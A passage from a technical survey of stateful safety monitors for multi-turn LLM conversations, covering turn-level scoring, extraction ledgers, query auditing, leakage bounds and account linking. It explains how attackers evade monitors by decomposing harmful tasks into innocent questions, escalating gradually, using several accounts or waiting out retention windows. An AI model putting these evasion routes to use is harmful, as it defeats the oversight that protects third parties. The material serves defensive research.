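The cumulative score added very little. In an approximate test that applied the rules to existing scores, the single-turn rule, the cumulative rule and the two combined gave essentially identical results, because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the thresholds. Using the fixed triggers alone reduced the share of dialogues stopped only slightly, from 49.5% to 45.5% with one model and from 46.3% to 43.7% with another. A running score helps only against attacks whose individual messages stay below the single-message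 threshold, so a test needs to include such attacks.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a network that scores the evolving conversation and was trained only on synthetic dialogues. The researchers tested it on 750 human-written attacks that escalate gradually and 222 harmless conversations of the same length. In 91.9% of pairs of one attack and one harmless conversation, the network gave the attack the higher score. This is useful evidence that training on synthetic dialogues can carry over to human ones. But every conversation in the test had three user turns, too few to show whether the network forgets too quickly or penalises long chats.

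Risk may build up unevenly. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* examined models' internal activity during structured dialogues and found that it drifted steadily away from the patterns associated with refusing, and that it changed abruptly when the dialogue assigned the model a role. A score that rises in small steps could lag behind such a change, so an operator would still want a separate rule for single messages.

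### Carrying a learned state

The *DeepContext* monitor replaces the single number with a list of 2,048 numbers, called a hidden state. When a message arrives, a small language model converts it into another list, $e_t$, that represents its meaning. A recurrent neural network then combines this with the old state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The network computes a proposed new state, $\tilde h_t$, from the message and the old state, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate $z_t$ sets how much of each entry to replace, so $1 - z_t$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the running score. Unlike $\lambda$, the gate depends on the message's content and on what came before. In principle, the network can learn to retain the question about holograms through ten turns of small talk while discarding the small talk itself.

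A final classifier takes both the updated state and the newest message as input. Albrethsen and colleagues gave it the message directly because a recurrent network can dampen the signal from a sudden, blatant request.

In one conversation from a public hacking event, the user began by asking what the model had recently learned about a politician, which the monitor scored at 0.05. The model replied that it could not change its knowledge without an authorised party, and the user asked who that was, which scored 0.07. The model then named the organisation whose representatives had that authority, and the score rose to 0.44. When the user asked "Who do you think I am?", the score reached 0.54 and the monitor blocked the exchange. That question is innocent by itself, but here it set up the next message, in which the user claimed to be an administrator from that organisation. Most of the rise came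 from the model's reply, which a monitor that reads only the user's messages would have missed.

In a test on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, *DeepContext* achieved an F1 of 0.84, with a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. The next best systems, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, both scored 0.67. *DeepContext*'s recall and precision correspond to false alarms on about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. It took 19 milliseconds per turn on a T4, an older and fairly modest graphics processor. The time per turn doesn't grow with the conversation, because the state has a fixed size.

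Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, a company that sells AI security products, and part of their training data is proprietary. The reported speed is plausible for such a small network, although the paper gives two very different times for one competitor, Granite Guardian (125 and 1,430 milliseconds). The accuracy is harder to interpret. The attacks had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, so a monitor that had partly learned to flag long conversations would score well. Automated attack programs produced half of the attacks. Most of the harmless conversations were general chat, instructions and software tasks, which are much easier to tell from an attack than harmless conversations that resemble one.

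A learned state is also hard to review because a person can't tell from its 2,048 numbers why the monitor flagged a conversation. The operator still needs the transcript to explain the decision.

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, another security company, prevent forgetting in a different way. Their monitor converts each message into a list of numbers and keeps all the lists. A second network then compares the lists and can look back at individual words. This is a compromise between re-reading and a fixed state, since the monitor converts each message only once but can still return to any of them.

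On 14,038 test conversations, the monitor caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a monitor, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. A simplified version of the monitor that just averages the lists caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%. Both versions had the same messages, so the loss came from weighting every message equally. This is the clearest evidence that harmless turns can hide an attack from a monitor that does so.

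The comparison with Claude needs more caution. Hu and colleagues trained their monitor on 98,626 conversations, and four of the five collections that supplied real harmless conversations for the test had also supplied some for training. They removed overlapping conversations, but their monitor still had the advantage of training on conversations in the same style. The test also includes synthetic attacks, and synthetic harmless conversations that the researchers wrote to resemble those attacks. Only about 4% of the attacks in the training data split a harmful task into innocent questions, while about half used a false pretext, such as a user pretending to be a journalist. High overall accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that the monitor detects decomposition.

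The monitor keeps only the latest 24 messages (about 12 exchanges) and at most 256 tokens from each. The longest conversation in the test had 102 messages, so by its end the monitor no longer had the first 78.

### Judging the next answer

All of these monitors estimate how suspicious the conversation looks. Shen and colleagues think the monitor should instead look for the point at which the user would have enough information to cause harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation delivered so far, the new question and the model's pending answer, then passes or blocks that answer. Exchange classifiers also read an answer in the context of the conversation, but TurnGate learns from examples that mark exactly which turn reaches that point.

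Let $g$ be the harmful goal and $x_t$ everything TurnGate can see at turn $t$, including the undelivered answer. The turn it should block is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1 \,\},$$

where Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$. If the information never becomes sufficient, $t^*$ is infinite and the monitor should block nothing.

In the ticket example, suppose the user already has a detailed answer about holograms and now asks about printing. If the model is about to reply that home printers vary in quality, TurnGate should pass the answer because it gives the user nothing useful. If the model is about to explain how to reproduce a hologram, TurnGate should block the answer, even though the user's question is the same.

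Shen and colleagues built training dialogues from 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless ones in chemistry and cyber security. A program played the user and tried different questions, returning to an earlier point whenever the model refused. After each answer, a language model judged whether the user had enough information to achieve the goal. This produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. They then trained Qwen3-4B in two stages, first on the correct decision at each turn and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage penalized blocking too early, too late or in a harmless dialogue.

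They compared it with other monitors on dialogues whose goals were not in its training data. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless dialogues in which the monitor, rather than the model, blocks an answer.

| Monitor | Reads the answers | Harmless dialogues blocked (over-refusal) | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmful dialogues blocked early | Harmful dialogues blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
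| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2) | No | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with general instructions | Yes | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | Yes | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | Yes | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful dialogues in time, roughly half of them before they became dangerous. Shen and colleagues count an early block as a partial failure, because an innocent user could have asked the same things up to that point. TurnGate's over-refusal rate was 16.6% on harmless dialogues designed to resemble attacks. That rate would be intolerable on ordinary traffic, but the rate for typical conversations is unknown.

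Reading the answers doesn't by itself explain the result. GPT-5.2 with general instructions also read them, yet it missed nearly twice as many attacks as the sequential monitor, which did not read them. Part of the difference is that GPT-5.2 was more reluctant to block, since it also blocked half as many harmless dialogues. Training on the exact turn seems to matter a lot, because the model trained only on whole-dialogue labels learned to block early and often. The main comparison doesn't show how much the answers contribute, because it has no version of TurnGate trained without them.

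The definition also creates a difficulty. Sufficiency depends on a harmful goal, so Shen and colleagues set $t^*$ to infinity for every harmless dialogue. If the fan and the forger receive the same four answers, the correct decision is to pass the fan's and block the forger's. TurnGate can't make both decisions correctly because it must infer the goal from the conversation when it runs.

TurnGate also loses accuracy outside the subject it was trained on. A version trained on cyber security missed 20.8% of harmful cyber security dialogues, while one trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of them. When each was tested on its own subject, the chemistry version blocked 2.6% of harmless dialogues and the cyber security version blocked 7.1%, compared with 16.6% for the combined version. Both missed about as many attacks as the combined version did. An operator might therefore do better with a separate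 monitor for each danger, if conversations can be reliably sent to the right one.

In another test, the simulated attacker could learn from being blocked and try a different approach. Attacks succeeded for 26% of the goals in the first round, which allowed five attempts, and for up to 68% after five rounds. The other monitors did worse, but the result still suggests that a monitor should keep a record of its blocks, because a user's repeated attempts after being blocked are evidence it would miss if it checked only the latest approach.

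In all the dialogues behind these figures, both the user's and the model's turns are synthetic. The simulated attacker may be more persistent than a typical person, and the simulated innocent user's conversations are probably tidier than those of real people, who change the subject, misunderstand answers and come back to a question the next morning.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the user's messages. The researchers argue that checking responses can be too late, because an AI agent's response can run code or change files before the check can act. They accept that their monitor can't use evidence that appears only in the response. Their argument is strong where software carries out tool calls immediately, but much weaker where the operator can hold each call until the monitor has read it.

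*THRD* (2026) takes a middle position by judging each answer after the user has received it and using the result when deciding about the next turn. Its rationale is that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation but does show where the conversation is heading. This works for the early pieces of a harmful whole, but it fails at the turn TurnGate looks for, because the user would receive the answer that completes the whole before the monitor judged it.

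### Summarising long transcripts

When a conversation is too long to re-read but its earlier turns matter too much to drop, the monitor can keep a summary of it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested this on AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave the agents 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or hiding a new administrator account, in an isolated environment where the commands actually ran. People reviewed and revised the tasks, some of which language models had drafted.

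Single commands often reveal little. In one task, an agent copied a user's pictures to another folder so that someone could steal them later. A monitor given only the commands classified this as ordinary file handling, but one also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning detected the planned theft. Even with this context, monitors built on Claude and GPT-4o models from 2024 and 2025 caught only 77% of the computer tasks on average.

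Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarisation, a method Anthropic had proposed. The monitor summarises each interaction separately, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This caught up to 13% more of the harmful tasks, even though summarising could lose evidence. The gain was larger for Claude Sonnet 4 than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A summary can bring together related actions that are far apart in the log, and a more capable model seems better at choosing what to keep.

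The gain is at most seven of the 52 tasks. The researchers measured only how many harmful tasks the monitor caught. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so the improvement might have come with more false alarms. Most runs finished within ten steps, which is short enough to read in full. The study therefore shows that organising the evidence can help, but it doesn't test summaries on tasks with hundreds of steps, where operators need them most.

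Shen and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They used Qwen3-4B to summarise each dialogue, then gave the summary to a standard safety classifier. An older version of Llama Guard missed 99% of the harmful dialogues when it read the summaries and 99.8% when it read the dialogues themselves. Qwen3Guard missed 81.5% with the summaries and 78.8% with the dialogues. Because both classifiers also did badly on the original text, the results don't show whether the summaries left out anything important. A better summary may not help a classifier that has learned to look for openly harmful text.

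The monitor can still lose evidence, because it has to summarise early messages before it is clear which details will matter. "The user asked how to check a second-hand ticket" is a fair summary of the first ticket question, but it leaves out the hologram. When the user later asks about printing, the monitor may have nothing to connect the two questions. A safer design would keep the original messages and link each line of the summary to them, so that the monitor rereads the exact words when suspicion rises.

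## Measuring what a user has already obtained

A complete transcript contains every answer a user has received, but it doesn't measure how close those answers bring the user to having all the information needed to do harm. To track this, a monitor needs a numerical extraction state, such as "46% of what a forger needs". Researchers worked on versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, first for databases of private records and later for prediction services that customers might copy.

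### What separate answers reveal together

In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) studied databases that release only statistics, such as a census database that gives out group totals but must not reveal anyone's individual record. In their terms, the UNKNOWN set contains the facts a user may not learn, and the KNOWN set contains the facts the user already has. Every answer enlarges the KNOWN set, and security fails once the two sets share a member. Whether the system should answer a question therefore depends on the query history, meaning all the answers it has already given that user. Access control in an operating system is simpler because the system can decide on access to each file separately.

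Their example is a database of nine political donors that reveals only the total given by a group, such as an industry or a region. The three donors in the sugar industry gave a total of $120,000, and the three in the Northeast gave a total of $90,000. Two people belong to both groups, so subtracting one total from the other cancels out their contributions and shows that the third sugar donor gave $30,000 more than the third Northeast donor. Someone who already knows that this Northeast donor gave $60,000 can work out that the sugar donor gave $90,000. Even without that knowledge, a user can calculate all nine contributions from the twelve totals that the database gives out.

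Dobkin and colleagues also worked out how many questions such an attack needs. Suppose each question asks for the total of exactly $k$ records, no two questions share more than $r$ records, and the user knows $\ell$ records in advance. To learn one new record, the user needs at least

$$1 + \frac{k-(\ell+1)}{r}$$

questions. With ten records per question, an overlap of at most one and no prior knowledge, the minimum is ten questions. If the user already knows five records, it drops to five. If the user knows nothing but the questions may share three records, it drops to four. An operator can therefore protect the database by limiting both the overlap and the number of questions. Without such limits, Dobkin and colleagues expected it to be very hard to tell whether a series of simple questions would expose someone.

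A chatbot provider can't copy this guarantee, which depends on knowing exactly which records each question covers and on every answer being truthful. There is no way to measure the overlap between a question about ticket holograms and one about printing, for example. But the formula does show why a count of questions is a poor extraction state, since the number a user needs depends on what they already know and on how much the questions overlap.

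### When a refusal gives something away

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe offline auditing as checking a collection of past questions and answers for anything forbidden. Online auditing means deciding whether to answer each new question, so the two correspond roughly to asynchronous and inline monitoring. *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, points out that an offline auditing method can't simply be used online, because refusals may leak information.

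Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol, and the database returns $90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Bob. If the answer is lower than $90,000, giving it would reveal that Carol earns $90,000, so the system refuses. If the answer is $90,000, the system can give it safely, because Carol might earn any amount up to that. The user can infer Carol's salary from a refusal.

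A simulatable auditor avoids this by basing its decision only on the new question and what it has already told the user, not on the true answer. The user could therefore have predicted the decision and learns nothing from it. Here the auditor would refuse the second question whatever the true answer was, since one of the possible answers would expose Carol, so it also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and considers it, along with past answers, when judging the next question.

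Monitors that read the model's pending answer, as TurnGate does, could leak information in the same way. If a monitor blocks an answer only when the model is about to confirm a user's guess, the block itself confirms the guess. A monitor that reads only the question avoids this, but it can't detect whether the answer would have been useful. The leak is probably small in most conversations, because a user can't distinguish a correct block from a false alarm. An extraction record should still include blocks as well as answers.

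### Scoring how much of a model someone has copied

A customer of a prediction service can try to copy the model behind it by sending many inputs and training a new model on the outputs. This is called model extraction. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor that shows the model's owner how much of the model each customer could have copied, as a percentage they call the extraction status. They worked with decision trees, which are simple models that apply a series of tests to an input, such as whether a person's income exceeds some amount. Each path through the tests ends at a "leaf", which gives the prediction.

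In one version, the monitor builds the copy that the user could have built. It trains its own tree $T_u$ on the user's queries and the service's responses, then compares this tree with the owner's tree $T_O$ on a set of validation examples $S$:

$$\text{extraction status} = \frac{IG(S, T_u)}{IG(S, T_O)} \times 100.$$

$IG$ is information gain, which measures how much a tree reduces uncertainty about each example's class. If the original tree removes two bits of uncertainty and the copy removes half a bit, the extraction status is 25%.

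Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of storage and computation, so Kesarwani and colleagues also tried a more compact record. For each leaf, the monitor keeps only the lowest and highest values the user has tried for each input feature. Suppose a leaf covers people aged 20 to 60 with incomes up to $100,000, and the user's queries there range from age 30 to 50 and from $20,000 to $70,000. These queries span half the age range and half the income range, so the user has covered a quarter of the leaf. The monitor adds up the covered areas for each class and weights the classes by how common they are.

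Either version can also score several users together. Checking every possible group takes far too long, so the monitor starts with the user who has learned most and repeatedly adds whoever raises the joint score most. In one test with ten simulated attackers, the extraction status after 1,000 queries each was 28% for one user, 51% for three together and 69% for five. Three times 28% would be 84%, so the users had learned some of the same things. An operator who suspects that several accounts are linked can't add up their scores, and needs a record of what each one obtained.

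The first version sometimes overestimated the quality of the attacker's copy. One attack recovered the tree leaf by leaf and ignored other information in the responses, which the monitor counted. Counting it seems right for a warning, because the attacker could later use the same responses to improve the copy without sending another query.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) explains that attackers use what they have learned to design more informative queries, which reduces the number they need. Two customers who have each sent 1,000 queries may therefore have learned very different amounts. Counting queries would be much simpler than measuring what each customer has learned, but it would miss this difference.

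The percentage has a clear meaning here because the owner has the complete tree to compare with. Nobody has an equally complete description of what a person needs to know to commit fraud or build a weapon.

### Leakage as a change in belief

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what a user has learned by how much their beliefs change. They consider an "inferential adversary", who doesn't need the model to write anything forbidden and only has to infer it from permitted answers. Let $q$ be a harmful question, $a^*$ its correct answer, and $h$ what the user has taken from the conversation. The leakage is

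$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^* \mid h,q)}{p(a^* \mid q)},$$

where $p(a^* \mid q)$ is the user's belief in the correct answer before the conversation and $p(a^* \mid h,q)$ the belief after it. IIL stands for impermissible information leakage. The table shows some values, using natural logarithms.

| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
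| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

The top two rows use an example from Glukhov and colleagues. Belief rises ninefold in both, but a user who ends at 0.009 still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by the final belief makes that user's leakage a hundred times smaller than the other's. In the third row, the user mostly knew the answer already, so the conversation added little. In the last row, the conversation misled the user, so the leakage is negative. The formula counts only belief in the forbidden answer, whereas mutual information, a standard measure, would also count growing confidence in something false or harmless.

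The researchers tested the idea with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small language model played the attacker, so they could use the probabilities it gave to each option as a measure of its beliefs. It questioned a larger model while a safety classifier filtered both the questions and the answers. With one attacker model, leakage on the biology questions averaged 0.95 when the attacker asked harmless-looking subquestions, compared with 0.43 for a conventional jailbreak. The classifier raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack for the subquestions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. A typical attack had about six interactions. A second attacker model showed the same pattern with lower figures. For the first model, the difference on chemistry questions was too small to be statistically reliable.

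These were 2024 models, so the amounts leaked are weak evidence about today's services. More importantly, the method that extracted more information raised fewer flags, so an operator who ranked users by flags would have put the less successful attacker first.

A provider can't read a user's beliefs, but it could use a small model as a stand-in, as the researchers did. The monitor would test the stand-in on a restricted question before and after showing it the answers the user had received. Any improvement would give an estimate of how much those answers teach someone with the same starting knowledge as the stand-in. A chemist or a teenager would start with different knowledge, so the estimate might not hold for them.

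### What a limit on leakage would cost

Suppose a provider wants to guarantee that no user learns more than a fixed amount. It might first ensure that each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the user asks and for every starting belief it considers plausible. Glukhov and colleagues prove that $k$ questions asked in separate sessions then leak at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I_{A_q}\big((q_j,a_j);\, H^{j-1} \mid p_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

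The first term adds up the separate allowances. In the second, $A_q$ is the set of forbidden answers, $H^{j-1}$ is the record of the earlier questions and answers, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the user's starting belief. The second term accounts for dependence between the answers, and is zero if they are independent or fully determined given that belief. In that case, 100 answers that each leak at most 0.01 leak at most 1 in total.

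One way to enforce the limit is to return the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise, where

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

and $L_{\max}$ is the largest expected leakage from any single answer. Suppose the provider wants to limit total leakage to 0.5 over 100 questions, which allows 0.005 per answer. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, then $t$ is 0.01 and the service replies to one question in a hundred. Its usefulness falls to 1% as well, assuming that an empty reply is worth nothing. The provider could apply this only to dangerous subjects, but honest people who ask about those subjects would get almost no help.

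A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn under any mechanism of this kind. The limit can be high when the honest user wants to know something unrelated to the harmful goal, or when the answers make an attacker more confident in harmless conclusions. Someone asking about orchids, for example, loses nothing because the answers don't help a forger. But the fan with the second-hand ticket wants to know what a genuine hologram looks like, and so does the forger.

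The random mechanism has to be so strict because it keeps no record of earlier answers. Glukhov and colleagues assume that an attacker can use independent sessions, so the mechanism must limit the leakage from every answer in advance. A monitor with user-level state could instead let the model answer normally until the user's estimated total leakage approached the limit. Most users would never reach that point. This is a strong argument for keeping an extraction state, although the researchers didn't test such a monitor, and an attacker with ten accounts could extract up to ten times the limit.

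### How much a better model reveals

The amount a user obtains also depends on the model. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when someone asks a model $k$ permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. They compare the deployed model with an ideal one that has learned its training data perfectly. $R^*$ is the probability that combining the ideal model's answers produces something forbidden, and $R_n$ is the same probability for a deployed model of size $n$. The excess loss $\Delta_n^{(i)}$ is how much worse the deployed model is than the ideal one at predicting answers to the $i$-th question. The theorem is

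$$\left|R_n - R^*\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_n^{(i)}}.$$

The better a model reproduces the answers implied by its training data, the closer its combined risk must be to the risk latent in that data.

The proof uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Excess loss equals the average divergence between the ideal and deployed answers. Because the answers are independent, their divergences add up. Combining the answers can't increase the total, because whoever combines them has only those answers to work with. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ, which introduces the square root.

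With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02 for each, the limit is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. If the ideal model's risk is 0.6, the deployed model's risk lies between about 0.38 and 0.82. With fifty questions, the limit is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, so the deployed model's risk could be anything from 0 to 1. Keeping the limit at 0.22 with fifty questions would require reducing the excess loss to 0.002 per question.

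The theorem doesn't imply that larger models are always more dangerous, or that a model can produce a harmful whole when its training data lacks the ingredients. It also doesn't determine a particular user's extraction state, because it describes an average over sets of questions. The proof assumes each set is fixed before the answers arrive, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the next question after reading the last answer. The independence assumption is reasonable for separate sessions but fails within one conversation, where each answer depends on earlier ones. A provider can't measure the excess loss exactly, because nobody has the ideal model.

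Liao and colleagues also split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and changed only the model that answered them. The same program combined the answers each time, and four language models judged which result gave more practical help. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answers from the larger models could be combined into more harmful results than answers from the smaller ones. The judges were not human experts, and the researchers report that some pairs of judges agreed poorly. But if a user can get more help from a better model by asking the same questions, a record of the questions alone becomes a less accurate measure of what the user has obtained whenever the provider releases a better model.

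### A ledger for the ticket forger

An extraction ledger lists the parts of a harmful task and records how much of each part the user has obtained. Suppose selling fake concert tickets has five parts, and the monitor scores each from 0 (nothing) to 1 (complete). The scores are invented.

| Part | Obtained so far |
|---|---|
| What the security features look like | 1 |
| How to print a convincing ticket at home | 0.8 |
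| How to photograph it for a listing | 0.5 |
| Where to sell it | 0 |
| A barcode that the venue's scanners accept | 0 |

The average is $(1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.46$, which suggests that the user has nearly half of what they need. The lowest score for any part is 0, which suggests that the user can't yet do anything. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.4, only the average triggers an alarm.

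An average suits cases where each part is valuable by itself, such as the copied regions of a decision tree. The minimum suits a task that fails if any part is missing, but it gives no warning. If the user completes four of the five parts, the average is 0.8 but the minimum is still 0. The minimum rises to 1 only when the last part arrives, so a monitor that checks after delivery is too late. An operator could use the average to decide which users to watch more closely, and the minimum, recalculated to include the pending answer, to decide when to block.

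Changing the list can matter more than changing the formula. The names of resale sites are public, so the monitor could reasonably give every user a score of 1 for that part. This raises the average to 0.66, but the minimum stays at 0 because of the barcode. A forger who sells online may not need a working barcode, since the buyer won't discover the problem until the concert. Removing the barcode from the list leaves scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 1, so the average rises to 0.825 and the minimum to 0.5, even though the user has received no new answers. The new list also gives every user an average of 0.25 before they have asked anything, so the operator would have to move the threshold.

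Experts on the harm therefore have to agree on which parts are essential. They may be able to do this for a few severe dangers, such as particular chemical weapons, but agreement is much less realistic for fraud, where almost any part has a substitute.

### What counts as obtained

The scores in the ledger have to come from the model's answers, since a refused request adds nothing to what the user has obtained. Liao and colleagues propose a defence that searches past sessions for related questions, but it stores only the questions, so it has no record of whether the model refused or answered in full. The ledger also needs to record which details each answer contained, because two answers raise the score to 1 if they cover different halves of the printing process but leave it at 0.5 if they cover the same half.

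Wrong answers make the user's progress harder to measure. If the model describes the hologram incorrectly, the user has made less progress than the answer's length and confidence suggest. The monitor needs the correct description to detect the mistake. This is a minor problem for ticket holograms, but for weapons it means that the provider must store and protect accurate, dangerous information. The belief measure can give a misleading answer a negative score, but a cautious operator would count it as zero. Otherwise, if the user discovered the error and asked again, the negative score would hide some of what they had learned.

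A ledger also can't show what a user knew beforehand. Someone who works in a print shop may need no help with printing, and someone else may have got that help from another company's chatbot. The ledger understates how much these people know. If the print-shop worker does ask about printing, it overstates how much the service has contributed. The operator has to decide whether to estimate how close a user is to causing harm or how much closer the service has brought them. Glukhov and colleagues account for prior knowledge by requiring their limit to hold for every starting belief in a chosen range, which is safe but makes the limit stricter for everyone.

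Public information raises a similar problem. A user who could find the names of resale sites in seconds gains almost nothing by asking a chatbot, so it makes sense to give those names little weight. But collecting and organising public facts can be valuable. Liao and colleagues told their judges to count a text as practical help when it fitted fragments into a usable whole or made the task easier to carry out. A ledger that ignored all public information would miss an answer that turned twenty scattered facts into a plan.

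### Proposals and deployed systems

None of the deployed monitors described so far is documented as keeping an extraction ledger, though a provider could keep one without disclosing it. Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's probes produce suspicion scores. OpenAI's safety summaries record signs of risk but not the total amount of restricted information a user has received.

The closest examples of measuring what a user has already obtained come from research, such as Isak and Dressman's proposal to track components. TurnGate gives a yes or no answer but no running total. Kesarwani and colleagues calculated percentages for models on BigML, a commercial platform, but they simulated the attackers. Liao and colleagues' system gives only a verdict of harmful or benign, and they describe it as "not a deployable end-to-end defense".

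Suspicion scores are much easier to deploy because one classifier can cover many subjects, whereas a ledger needs a separate list for every harm.

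## Linking sessions and accounts

Suppose the ticket forger asks about holograms on Monday and about printing in a new session on Thursday. A monitor can connect the two questions only if it finds Monday's record and adds to it. It usually finds the record through an identifier that arrives with each request, such as an account name. If the identifier is missing or misleading, the monitor must rely on other signs that the two sessions belong together, such as a common purpose, the same payment card or closely matched timing.

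### Choosing an identifier

In a provider's own chat product, the account is the natural identifier. Much other traffic comes from applications that businesses build on the provider's API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. A homework app, for instance, sends all its pupils' questions with its own API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. The provider therefore sees one customer, even though thousands of pupils may be using the app.

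To tell an application's users apart, OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same random-looking string, so OpenAI can connect a user's requests without receiving the username or email address itself.

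The identifier is optional, and it works only if the application uses it consistently. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so an app that handles both text and speech has to send the same value to each, or one user will look like two. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID. A returning visitor then gets a new identifier, so the monitor has only conversation-level state.

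The choice of identifier also determines who is held responsible for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and looks for organisations whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels. Safety identifiers let it trace those requests to one end user instead of holding the whole organisation responsible. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, warns customers that if they supply no end-user identifier, the model provider receives the same identity for all their users, and one person's misuse can get everyone blocked.

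| Identifier | What it groups together | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything sent under one login | One person may have several accounts, and colleagues may share one |
| Organisation or API key | All the traffic one customer pays for | It combines everyone who uses the customer's product |
| Hashed end-user identifier | One user of one application | The same person may have a different identifier in another application |
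| Session ID | One visit by someone who hasn't logged in | The next visit looks like a new person |

### What the record contains

A user-level record also needs a time limit. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for the same period. If the forger waits five weeks between questions, a 30-day record never contains two of them. A one-year record would contain all four, but it would include more of other users' questions. Over a year, an ordinary concertgoer might ask about holograms, printing, photographs and resale sites for unrelated reasons.

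The monitor can store the raw prompts and responses or something smaller, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI's logs may contain both. Raw text is more useful because a reviewer can read it and the monitor can reinterpret an old question when a new one changes its meaning. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another reason to keep it. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, and the whole series is much easier to recognize as an attack than a single variation, which may look like a clumsy request.

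An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings let a monitor search many old questions quickly, but a reviewer can't read the embeddings themselves. A summary is readable, but it may leave out the hologram. A counter of past flags takes up almost no space, but it would stay at zero for the ticket forger, and it can't distinguish four flags about one project from four unrelated false alarms.

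### A benchmark for monitoring users

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a record of past prompts helps a monitor recognise a harmful user. They assume the attacker runs a weak model without safeguards on his own computer and uses a provider's strong model, which refuses harmful requests. He uses the weak model to split up a harmful task and combine the strong model's answers. The defender can follow everything he sends under one stable account, and succeeds by flagging him before he finishes.

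The researchers measure what the attacker gains from the strong model as "misuse uplift":

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Here $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already complete every task, the uplift is zero and stopping the attacker at the provider achieves little.

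Existing tests were poorly suited to measuring how well splitting questions gets around safeguards, because weak models could solve many of the tasks alone and guarded models answered many of the harder questions. Brown and colleagues therefore generated thousands of new multiple-choice questions. They kept 50 in biology that were too hard for the weak models, that guarded models refused, and that strong models without such safeguards could answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting had less of an advantage over ordinary jailbreaks against models that refused less, and ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

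They then tested how well a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, could recognise the pieces one at a time. They measured this by AUC, which is how often the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on conventional jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both kinds of attack raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but the pieces remained much harder to recognise.

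For the user-level test, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts. They compared two ways of choosing which prompts the monitor reads:

- A rolling window contains the user's latest prompts. It worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but a long run of innocent questions pushed the harmful ones out.
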